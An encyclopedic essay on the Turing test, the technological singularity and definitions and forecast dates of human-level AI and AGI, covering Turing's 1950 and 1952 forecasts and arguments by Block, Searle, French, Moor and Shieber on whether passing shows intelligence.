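# The Turing test, the singularity and the date of human-level AI

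## What the two criteria are meant to settle

People use the Turing test and the technological singularity to say when artificial intelligence (AI) has caught up with human beings or surpassed them. In the Turing test, a judge communicating by text tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 under the name "imitation game". The singularity is a hypothetical turning point in technological history, and writers disagree about what would change.

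In the best-known form of the test, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a judge holds two conversations at once, one with a person and one with a computer pretending to be a person. The conversations can cover almost any subject, and the judge then says which one is with the computer. The computer passes if it misleads judges often enough. The result does not depend on how the computer works or what it can do outside the conversation.

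The word "singularity" has at least three meanings. The most popular is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good described this in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, stressed that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own would do. Other writers mean the date at which some measure of technology or output, extrapolated along its growth curve, becomes enormous or even infinite.

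A Turing test is used to judge one machine, while a singularity would be a change in world history that no test session could check for. The physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) gave a compact version of the argument that connects them in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In this argument, once AI systems have human-equivalent knowledge and reasoning, they can work as engineers on their own improvement, and progress then accelerates beyond what people can follow. Human-level AI therefore triggers the singularity, and the Turing test is a way of noticing that human-level AI has arrived, which is why people quote both when they want to name the decisive moment.

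Either criterion could still be met without the other. A program might hold a charming conversation but be useless at engineering. A superb engineering system might fail the Turing test because it wouldn't lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* points out that the question "Are you a machine?" would quickly expose such a system.

### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

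Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad rather than narrow ability, and most writers set it at or above the human level. A chess program is the standard example of narrow ability, since it can beat every living player but do nothing else. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, which is roughly how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

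Gubrud's 1997 paper contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence", for systems that could replace human brains in industrial and military operations, but AI researchers did not notice it. The phrase spread after the researcher Shane Legg suggested it independently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates his suggestion to 2001, and Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates it to "2002 or so". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI at the time. They thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and replaced it with Legg's phrase.

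The meaning has changed since then. Gubrud's definition was based on replacing people. The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, required a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, and to solve varied problems, including kinds unknown when it was built, but did not compare it with humans. By 2018, OpenAI's charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording appears in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, which compiles some twenty definitions and descriptions from 1947 to 2025, hardly any two of them interchangeable.

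Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when anyone can announce its arrival, and that such an announcement affects company valuations, regulation and contracts.

### Definitions, evidence and resolution criteria

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the thing. Being able to see the road is necessary for being a good driver, but not sufficient.

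Passing a driving test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a good driver. A farmer who has driven trucks on private land for forty years may be an excellent driver without ever having taken the test, and a nervous learner may pass on a quiet morning without being a good driver. But a pass is still evidence of skill, because people who pass drive better on average than people who fail. A longer test in heavier traffic would be better evidence.

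A good driver might be defined as a person who drives safely, in all ordinary conditions, for years, but that definition provides no quick way to check whether someone meets it. The driving test supplies evidence of that. The examiner's marking sheet, which lists the faults that mean failure, serves a third purpose. The licensing office uses it to decide who gets a licence, even when the examiner has private doubts.

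Bets and forecasting questions need resolution criteria, the written conditions a referee uses to decide the outcome. Good criteria leave the two sides little to argue about afterwards, but the referee may have to rule that a machine has passed because it meets those conditions, even though it lacks the ability both bettors had in mind.

Turing proposed his test as evidence of thinking. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reads him as holding that doing well in the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, "and therefore not a definition"; he said in 1952 that he did not want to give one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a weaker claim to him, that success gives good grounds to suppose that a machine has intelligence of the human kind. If passing were sufficient, no later evidence could overturn the conclusion that the machine thinks, but if passing only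 gives good grounds, later evidence could outweigh it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* notes this of the philosopher James Moor's version, in which an impressive performance in one game need not outweigh poor ones in later games.

Turing's description of his test is incomplete as a resolution criterion because he did not specify how long a game should last, how many games a machine should play, or what score counts as a pass. The famous figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from his forecast for the year 2000, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as adjustable settings of the test. Anyone who wants to bet on the Turing test therefore has to add numbers, and a machine that passes with one set may fail with another. The singularity has no test at all, and a referee would have to look for different things depending on which version the bettors meant.

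### What "human-level" leaves open

The phrase "human-level" is hard to apply to machines because they improve unevenly across tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote from evidence published before December 2025, calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the same system excels on difficult benchmarks and fails at some basic tasks. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, preferred the word "spiky" in remarks that NDTV reported. He thinks AI models are already "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but can still fall short in common sense.

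Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to put a number on this in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and split that into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's profile shows the difficulty well. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

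Such a system is 57 per cent of the way to human level only if strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to that assumption and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages controlled by a number, *p*. At *p* = 1 the result is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores lower the result more. One well-known average of this kind is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's ten results therefore give 57 per cent under the ordinary average and zero under the geometric mean, and the choice between the two formulas depends on a view about what intelligence is.

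The choice of people to compare with the machine matters as much. Hendrycks and colleagues use one well-educated adult, not the pooled knowledge of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would give the sample and the machine the same tasks in ten mental faculties, then work out what percentage of the people the machine outperforms in each. These ten faculties also differ from the ten that Hendrycks and colleagues use. The list has separate entries for metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition, but not for mathematics.

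Burnell and colleagues use the results to distinguish a machine that falls below the median person in at least one faculty, a machine above the median in all ten, and a machine at the 99th percentile in all ten. The second machine would be more capable than an average person, because half the sample beats the median in any one faculty but far fewer people beat it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one person in 1,024. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, though still less than half.

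Definitions of human-level AI also differ in the range of work they cover. In a 2014 survey paper, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a research group that regularly surveys AI researchers, asks about unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both call their threshold "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, though the term now usually has the AI Impacts meaning. A machine could meet the 2014 definition while unable to do a third of all professions, but the AI Impacts definition isn't met if there is even one task that machines can't do better and more cheaply than humans. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had suggested an "employment test" that avoids an all-or-nothing threshold by measuring progress as the fraction of jobs that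 machines can do acceptably.

Test conditions also matter. Aguilera Briones lists access and effort, along with the choice of humans and tasks, among the hidden parameters of any claim to be "better than the average human". Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that can search the internet during a history quiz. The quiz then measures its ability to search rather than its memory, so a fair comparison would at least give the human participants the same tools.

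Some critics would drop the human comparison. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way", and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same observation about human specialisation in 2022 but concluded that people should say "human-level AI" instead of "AGI". Müller and Bostrom had deliberately avoided the notion of a general human level. The criticism is a reason to avoid the word "general", but a weaker reason to drop the comparison with people, because most of those who ask for a date want to know when machines will be able to do what people do, however specialised that is.

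With so many settings, the same evidence can qualify a system as AGI under one definition but not another. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological profile and efficiency in learning new skills did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person scored a hand-picked set of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

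### How to read a median date

Forecasts of human-level AI usually give a median date, the date by which a forecaster or group thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the criterion will be met. To find it, the forecaster assigns a probability to each future year and to "never", then adds up the yearly probabilities from the present until the total reaches one half. A forecaster who thinks the criterion will probably never be met has no median date.

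The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, whose figures Aguilera Briones quotes, put the chance of HLMI at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that it arrives between those dates and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives after 2047 or never, so it is wrong to summarise the result as "researchers expect it in 2047". Neither its arrival in 2035 nor its absence in 2060 would refute the figures. A group's median can also hide a split. If half a panel favours 2035 and the other half 2075, the midpoint is 2055, a date that none of them chose.

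A median date also applies only to the criterion it was given for. The same survey asked about the full automation of labour, when every occupation could be fully automated, and the median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the median for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though occupations consist of tasks and such machines ought to be able to fill every occupation as well.

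## Turing's imitation game and his two forecasts

Turing (1950) introduced his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator, who knows the two only as X and Y, questions them both and then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. They type their replies so that the interrogator can't tell them apart by voice. If asked how long his hair is, the man can describe a woman's haircut. The woman can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help her much because the man can type the same words.

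Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He allowed only digital computers to play. The interrogator can raise almost any subject but can't demand a practical demonstration, so a player may boast of great strength without proving it. The machine may also deceive. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error there, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would expose it.

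### Whether the judge is still guessing gender

If the machine takes the man's part and nothing else changes, it plays against a woman and must try to pass for one. Some commentators, including S. G. Sterrett and S. Traiger, read the test this way. On this reading, the judge could spend the whole game thinking about gender and never look for signs of a machine, which might make the machine's task easier.

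Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this reading is unlikely. In his introduction to Turing's paper, he points to a later passage in which a man takes the part of B, which would make no sense if the machine had to imitate a woman. Turing described the test without mentioning women in a 1951 radio talk, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said that the machine had to pretend to be a man. "Man" then commonly meant any human being, and the philosopher William Rapaport reads it that way here in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026). Copeland has the better case, because the woman-imitating version depends on one ambiguous sentence and several later passages conflict with it.

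Copeland argues that the game between the man and the woman sets the score the machine needs, though Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called it a "red herring". If interrogators misidentify the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine does as well as the men when interrogators misidentify it equally often. If the men were poor liars and succeeded only ten times, the machine would need only ten. On this reading, the standard depends on how well men imitate women, and experimenters can't know it until they have run those games.

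In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) adopted Copeland's reading and ran both games. According to their review, earlier experimenters had used benchmarks Turing never specified, such as 50 or 70 per cent.

### Judges, opponents and time

Turing left the length and number of games open, but he suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right.

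Turing's 1950 forecast refers to an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he wanted a jury of people who were not experts on machines. In a 1948 version of the test, which used chess instead of conversation, he asked for a judge who was a rather poor player. Copeland would also exclude experts on the mind, who might know of quirks in human psychology that a machine could not copy. Excluding experts makes the test easier to pass, because a specialist may notice a giveaway that an ordinary judge would miss.

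Turing also left the human opponent almost undefined, although he realised that the choice could matter. He estimated that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to play well, "at any rate against a blind man". He believed that the brain uses most of its storage to retain visual impressions, so a sighted opponent might be harder to match. Elsewhere in the 1950 paper, he left out the opponent and compared the game to an oral examination that tests whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

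Because of these gaps, Rapaport concludes that there is no such thing as "the" Turing test, only a collection of similar tests.

### Why Turing replaced "Can machines think?"

Turing's paper opens with the question "Can machines think?" He objected to answering it by studying what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think", because that would turn the matter into an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. The game let him ask a question in clearer words. It also separated intellectual abilities from physical ones, since he saw no point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin.

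Rapaport suggests a further reason, which Turing did not state. For many people in 1950, "machines can think" was a contradiction in terms, and a 1958 Merriam-Webster dictionary still included "unintelligent" in one of its definitions of a machine. If the word "machine" rules out thought, people polled will answer "no" however capable machines become.

Turing did not claim that the new question was equivalent to the old one. He pointed out that a man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but this would not show that he couldn't think. In the same way, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs so much from human thought that the judge would spot it easily. Turing called this objection "a very strong one". He replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well, but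 that reply doesn't cover machines that fail the game and may still think.

If passing the test is sufficient for thinking, machines began to think no later than the date of the first pass, and may have begun years earlier in a form that the game could not detect. If passing is not sufficient, as several later philosophers have argued, that date does not establish when machines began to think.

### The forecast for the year 2000

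Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to programme computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. These computers would have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits.

To fulfil the forecast, a machine would have to mislead the judge in at least three games out of ten. This is a modest standard, since a judge who tossed a coin would be wrong in about five. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed the figure, reporting that Turing expected computers to deceive the judge 70 per cent of the time.

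Turing's description of the game sets only one standard, the comparison with the man and the woman, but later contests took the 70 per cent figure from his prediction and used it as a pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues criticise the organisers of a 2014 event for declaring on that basis that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. The five-minute limit also comes from the prediction, yet even Rapaport, who complains that the test is underspecified, lists it among the rules of the imitation game.

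Turing wanted someone to check his prediction. He wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". The five-minute limit and the 70 per cent figure are suitable criteria for settling a bet on whether he was right about the year 2000. A machine that meets them confirms his forecast, but he never said that meeting them would show that the machine could think.

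Turing gave thin reasons for choosing fifty years and admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He thought that computers were probably fast enough already, that engineers would be able to supply the storage, and that most of the work would be programming. He could write about a thousand digits of programme a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. Working every day at that rate, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, close to the billion he thought the game required. But this calculation assumes the fifty years rather than deriving them, and with 120 programmers it would give twenty-five. Turing hoped it would be quicker to write a simple programme resembling a child's mind and then teach it.

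In the same passage, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. This forecast is about language, so the natural way to check it is to survey how people use the word "think", a method he had rejected for his original question. Rapaport judges that by 2026 most people no longer found the phrase "machines can think" contradictory, but educated opinion had not accepted that any machine had passed the test.

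### "At least 100 years"

Turing gave a much later date in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion on the BBC's Third Programme. The other speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January.

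The test Turing described on the radio differs from the one in his paper. A jury questions one candidate at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. Each jury judges many times, so that its members can't just answer "machine" every time. The machine can wait before it answers or make spelling mistakes, and it passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury. When Braithwaite asked whether he could ask the machine what it had eaten for breakfast, Turing replied that he could ask anything.

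Newman then said that the match would be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," which puts the earliest date at 2052.

The wording of this answer needs checking, because no recording survives and the text Copeland published comes from a script that the BBC had not compared with the broadcast. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, reports that all four speakers departed from the original script and that Turing made the most changes. The final version survives in the BBC's archives. Proudfoot, who studied the scripts, also quotes Turing as saying "at least 100 years", so this part of the answer seems secure.

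Proudfoot treats it as a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. This is fair if "his test" means the one with no questions barred, but Turing did expect machines to reach the lower standard of his 1950 forecast by about then. The two forecasts are compatible, since he expected a limited performance to be possible in about fifty years and a fuller one to take at least a hundred. Both would have been right if a machine had misled three judges in ten after five minutes of questioning in 2000, and no machine had withstood unlimited questioning before 2060.

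Time is the clearest difference between the two tests. The 1950 rules already allowed almost any question, so Newman's "no questions barred" added little. But a five-minute limit rules out most questions in practice. A single thirty-second pause, like the one before the faulty sum, uses up a tenth of the time, and the judge has two players to question. A machine could get through such a game with a small stock of plausible remarks, whereas in a long examination it would have to stay consistent and follow the judge into subjects its programmers had not prepared for.

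It is less clear that the 1952 test demanded a higher score. Three judges in ten might count as "a considerable proportion", and Newman asked only when a machine would stand "any chance". Copeland nevertheless thinks Turing had greater success in mind. He takes the forecast to mean that jurors will misidentify the machine as often as they misidentify a man imitating a woman, but this comparison comes from the 1950 paper, and Turing did not mention it on the radio.

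The effect of seeing one candidate at a time is also uncertain. Copeland thinks it puts the machine at a disadvantage, because jurors determined not to be fooled start calling people machines. At the January 2000 contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, jurors mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. Temtsin and colleagues, by contrast, regard the version with two players and a judge as the harder one. Turing did not say that the change of format affected his date.

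A forecast between the other two makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to the stricter test. In a BBC talk in May 1951, eight months before the discussion with Newman, Turing said it was probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man. If a judge finds it extremely difficult to guess, the chance of being right should be close to 50 per cent, well below the 70 per cent in his 1950 forecast. Turing had made the test more demanding without moving the date. He compared the test to an oral examination and mentioned no time limit, though he may have been imagining a short one.

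He may therefore have become less optimistic during those eight months. In 1950 he had written that computers probably did not need to be faster, and in the 1951 talk he still thought that existing machines might well be fast enough. In January 1952 Newman objected that some programmes would take thousands of millions of years to run, and Turing replied that the time factor would involve "all the real technical difficulty". He also said that his own experimental machine had learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. He did not connect either remark with the hundred years, so they are only indirect evidence that he changed his mind. Removing the five-minute limit would by itself justify a later date, but the 1951 talk suggests that it does not explain all of the extra fifty years.

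## Whether passing the test shows intelligence

The first pass would show that machines had begun to think by that date only if nothing unintelligent could pass. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) uses two comparisons to explain why people disagree about whether passing shows intelligence. People who reject the test think of intelligence as like an illness, which a boy can fake to get out of school because it has a cause apart from its symptoms. People who accept the test think of intelligence as like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake for an hour because talking like that for an hour is what being fluent means.

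### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that would fake intelligence in conversation. A typist can type only so much in an hour-long test, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined a team of programmers listing all the conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

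The finished machine only searches this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can answer sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge types. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every joke and every argument beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems to be a genius until someone finds out how he does it.

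Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't require a machine to think as people do, and he would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he would count its intelligence as its own rather than theirs.

The size of the list is easy to work out for a short conversation. Suppose the keyboard has 30 symbols and the two sides together type 1,000 characters, or about 200 words. There are 30 possible first characters, 900 possible pairs and 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible strings of 1,000 characters. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

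Most of these strings are gibberish, but about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible texts of that length remain, because ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character. Block's rough figure for an hour's test is 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He allowed for 100 sentences and guessed, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from each time.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

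Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five binary digits of information, which comes to about 16.7 digits a second. A test lasting *t* seconds then has about 2 to the power 16.7*t* possible conversations. If the machine needs at least one digit of storage for each, the longest test it can pass is

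*t* = log₂(*S*) ÷ 16.7,

where *S* is the number of digits it can store.

He generously allowed one digit of storage for each Planck volume, a cube around 10⁻³⁵ metres across, in a sphere almost seven billion light years in radius, his figure for the universe. With that much storage, the machine could converse for less than 37 seconds. A universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add only 0.6 of a second, because each further second of conversation multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000.

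A store of that size would be useless in any case, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. When Shieber required a signal to travel to the edge of the store and back during the test, the longest conversation the machine could handle fell to about 27 seconds, or 90 words at the speaking rate he assumed. At a more realistic memory density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could handle 5.6 seconds.

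Block had already considered the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A definition of that kind has to hold in every case that anyone can coherently describe, including those that the laws of physics forbid. When people complained that the machine could pass only tests up to some fixed length, he answered that no human could pass one that lasted five hundred years. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that a machine must not depend on a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that this conceded his point, because the definition would then refer to the machine's internal workings.

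Shieber accepts that Block is right about the definition. But someone who wants to know whether an actual machine is intelligent doesn't need a rule that covers every conceivable universe. In our universe, a machine that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. The physical impossibility of Block's machine doesn't refute his argument about the concept, but it is a good reply to anyone who cites the machine as a reason to distrust a real test result.

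Block also suggested a machine that might be possible to build, combining a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words and turning the user's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Human players misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so the machine would only have to match them.

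Shieber's limit doesn't apply to this hybrid, because the hybrid doesn't store every conversation. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a proper counterexample must be exhaustive and can't rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That is fair in the philosophical debate, since nobody has shown that any set of tricks would fool a determined judge for an hour. In a five-minute test, however, a misleading pass is more likely to come from tricks than from an exhaustive table.

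### The Chinese room

Block objected to one crude kind of program, but the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules explain how to match Chinese symbols by shape alone, and which symbols to hand back when people outside pass in new ones. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the symbols he returns are the answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

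In what Searle calls the systems reply, critics say he is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, scratch paper and stored symbols. They argue that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

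This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The pancreas regulates blood sugar, for example, but nobody can do so deliberately. Searle therefore needs to explain why understanding is different. He replies that his English-speaking part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. This reply assumes that the Chinese part knows nothing more, which his critics dispute. Searle in turn accuses them of assuming that the system understands just because it gives the right answers, and neither side has shown that the other is wrong.

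In the robot reply, critics imagine the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle says this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's pictures reach him as more Chinese symbols, and the symbols he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know either of these things. His ignorance matters only if the man inside is the one who has to understand, and under the systems reply he isn't. The robot reply is therefore weak against Searle unless the systems reply also works, but the two are more plausible together than separately.

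Even critics of the Turing test disagree about Searle's argument. Block thinks some systems made of symbol-handling parts are intelligent, provided their internal states affect one another as human mental states do. Shieber thinks Searle's argument rests on "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against".

Searle's conclusion is about understanding and doesn't rule out competence. In fact, his argument works only if the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He could therefore accept an early date for HLMI, the AI Impacts threshold, and still deny that such machines will understand what they are doing.

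The Chinese room argument gives no reason to change the date of human-level AI if the criterion is the range of work that machines can do, as it is for HLMI. But if machines must understand what they say, then on Searle's view no program can meet the criterion just by running, and no conversation could show that a machine had met it.

### Whether an intelligent machine would have to pass

Turing conceded that a thinking machine might fail his test. The cognitive scientist Robert French developed this point in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders decide that a thing can fly if observers watching it on radar can't tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes can fly, but a helicopter or a bat would fail. French thought that the Turing test similarly detects human intelligence and misses other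 kinds.

French's examples are questions that draw on associations people form without noticing. A judge might ask both candidates how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or whether "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star better than a teddy bear. Before the test, the judge puts the same questions to a sample of people, and during the test compares the candidates' ratings with theirs. The judge could also measure reaction times, since people recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster when they have just seen "bread". French argued that such questions would gradually expose a machine without a human body and a human past, however intelligent it was.

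His later article *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012) gives an example. If you put your palms together with the fingers spread, then fold both middle fingers down until their knuckles touch, you can still separate your thumbs, index fingers and little fingers, but not your ring fingers. Anyone with hands can discover this in a few seconds, but not knowing it doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

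French didn't think the test could be saved by forbidding such questions, because ordinary conversation draws on the same associations all the time. Since 1990, language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have made a better reply possible. They learn to predict text from vast amounts of human writing, which preserves many of the associations French had in mind, and some of it may well describe the finger trick.

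A machine with no body might therefore answer many of French's questions as a person would. That would count against his prediction that only a being with human experience could pass. His point about what the questions measure would be unaffected, because a machine that rates cereal names as people do has shown only that it resembles them in this respect. Shieber defends passing the test as a sufficient sign of intelligence, but he calls the arguments that passing isn't a necessary one "simple, clear, uncontroversial" and singles out French's. So machines could do most human work years before any passed a demanding Turing test.

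In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI research and that pursuing it was harming the field. Engineers who want a machine to pass have to spend effort making it resemble a person, even hiding the things it does better than people. Hayes and Ford wanted machines that would extend human abilities instead.

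Their complaint is about what researchers should try to build, so it could be right even if passing the test were excellent evidence of intelligence. But it also gives a reason to trust a pass less when the builders were aiming for one. A system built to pass the test may do poorly at other tasks, just as a learner driver who has practised only on the examiner's usual route may pass the driving test and still drive badly elsewhere.

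### Passing as evidence

Moor proposed in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976) treating a pass as inductive evidence of thinking, not as a definition of it. Turing had replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. In a passage that Shieber quotes, Moor argued that if the question is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can judge whether the game is a good replacement for it. He thought people care about the game because success in it seems connected with thinking in the ordinary sense.

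The strength of this evidence depends on how often unintelligent machines would also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all intelligent machines would pass a certain hard test, but only 2 per cent of unintelligent ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a machine is intelligent by 25. A failure only about halves them, because half of the intelligent machines also fail, perhaps on questions like French's. If the test were so easy that 40 per cent of unintelligent machines passed, a pass would multiply the odds by just 1.25.

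Moor's reading accounts well for Block's machine. If someone opened a machine that had passed the test and found a table of stored conversations, they would withdraw the conclusion that it was intelligent, as people do whenever new evidence outweighs old. Shieber adds that a judge can learn about more than the answers a machine gives. He borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a questioner becomes almost certain of something by asking questions that the other party can't predict. A machine with good answers to 90 per cent of the possible questions would answer 50 randomly chosen ones well only about once in 200 attempts. A long run of good answers to unpredictable questions is therefore evidence of a general capacity, though not a logical proof of one.

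Searle's argument is harder to accommodate. He agrees that if a robot behaved like a person over a large range of situations, it would be rational to attribute mental states to it "as long as we knew nothing more about it". He would stop doing so if he learned that a program produced the behaviour. In a Turing test, everyone knows from the start that the machine is a computer running a program, so for anyone who agrees with Searle, passing is no evidence that the machine understands anything. Passing is still good evidence that it can hold a conversation.

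The strength of the evidence also depends on the judges. Rapaport describes a conversation in which someone pretended to be Hamlet while talking to ELIZA. Near the end, the program repeated an earlier remark that happened to fit the new context, and the user exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" Rapaport comments that this revealed more about the user than about ELIZA. Judges in real tests can also be poor examiners. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that their judges relied heavily on conversational style.

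### Applying the arguments to language models

In *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence* (*Science*, 2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that fluent conversation is not conclusive proof of general intelligence. She compares it with chess, which narrow programs came to play at the highest level without the general intelligence people once expected this to require.

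This is a serious problem for Moor's inference. People who can discuss a subject sensibly for an hour can usually do many other things as well, and a judge relies on experience of this when drawing conclusions from a conversation. A language model acquires its fluency differently, so it may lack those other abilities. The obvious remedy is to test for them separately. If a model also does good work in mathematics or engineering, that work is better evidence of its wider ability than conversation is, and a Turing test would add little further evidence.

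Rapaport is less interested in what the models really are than in how people respond to them. He argues that judges see only a system's output, just as people judge one another without examining neurons. He is therefore unpersuaded by the objection that a language model merely predicts the next word. The description is accurate, but he compares it to describing him as firing neurons while he writes an essay. Block disagrees, holding that the process can disqualify a machine from counting as intelligent whatever its output.

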